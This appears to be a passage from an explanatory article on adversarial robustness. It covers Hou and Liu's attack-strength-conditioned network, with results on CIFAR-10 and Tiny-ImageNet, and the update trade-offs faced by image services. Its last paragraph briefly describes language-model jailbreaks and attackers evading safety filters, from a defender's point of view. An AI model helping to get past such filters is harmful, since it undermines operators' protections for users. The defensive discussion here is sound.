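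$$F_\epsilon(x)=(1+\Gamma(\epsilon))\odot F(x)+B(\epsilon)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that each channel is multiplied by its own scale. During training, Hou and Liu draw $\epsilon$ at random from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 and run PGD at that limit. The additions increase a ResNet-18's parameters by 4.6%.

On CIFAR-10, TCN's accuracy was 93.85% on clean images and 45.16% under PGD at 8/255, when it was given the correct strength each time. Separate networks trained for each strength reached 95.09% and 43.10%. TCN also did well at strengths between those used in training. At 6/255, for example, its accuracy was 57.63%, compared with 54.47% for the network trained at 8/255.

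A real defender doesn't know how strongly an attacker has altered an image, or whether anyone has altered it. If TCN is run on the assumption that the image is clean and the attack strength is actually 8/255, accuracy falls from 45.16% to 11.68%. Hou and Liu leave estimating the strength to future work, and an attacker could try to fool the estimator too.

The safe choice is to assume an attack strength of 8/255 for every image. This gives 87.44% clean accuracy and 45.16% under attack, compared with 84.07% and 43.10% for an ordinary network trained at 8/255. The gain is useful and has little downside, but it may not carry over to harder tasks. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the larger version of TCN had 21.82% accuracy at 8/255, while a network trained for that strength had 39.61%.

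With TCN, a defender could avoid an update when an attacker changes the strength of a known attack within the trained range. Hou and Liu did not test l-infinity limits above 8/255, and their image experiments included no spatial or colour attacks. A defender who discovers the spatial attack StAdv would still need to train the network on it.

### Image services and language models

The right choice also depends on what the classifier is for. Dai and colleagues list social media filtering, surveillance, face authentication and watermark detection among the applications that need quick recovery from new attacks. They base this on what such systems should be able to do and do not describe how any operator updates its models. The figures above also come from research datasets, not from running services.

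A content moderation service can repair some of the damage after an update by rechecking recent posts with the new model, so a slower but more robust update is easier to accept. A face authentication service can't undo a wrongly accepted login this way, because an impostor may already have used the account. Its operator therefore has more reason to invest in the first model and to add other identity checks as soon as a new attack becomes known.

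Dai and colleagues also include jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a language model to produce content its safety training should prevent. As with attacks on image classifiers, nobody can list every jailbreak in advance, and a patch for one may leave others open or weaken earlier protection. But a language model's operator can also put a separate filter on prompts and answers, and update it without changing the model's weights. An image classifier's operator could likewise add a detector for a new attack while the main update trains. An attacker who learns about the filter or detector can try to evade it, so the operator has to test it together with the model.
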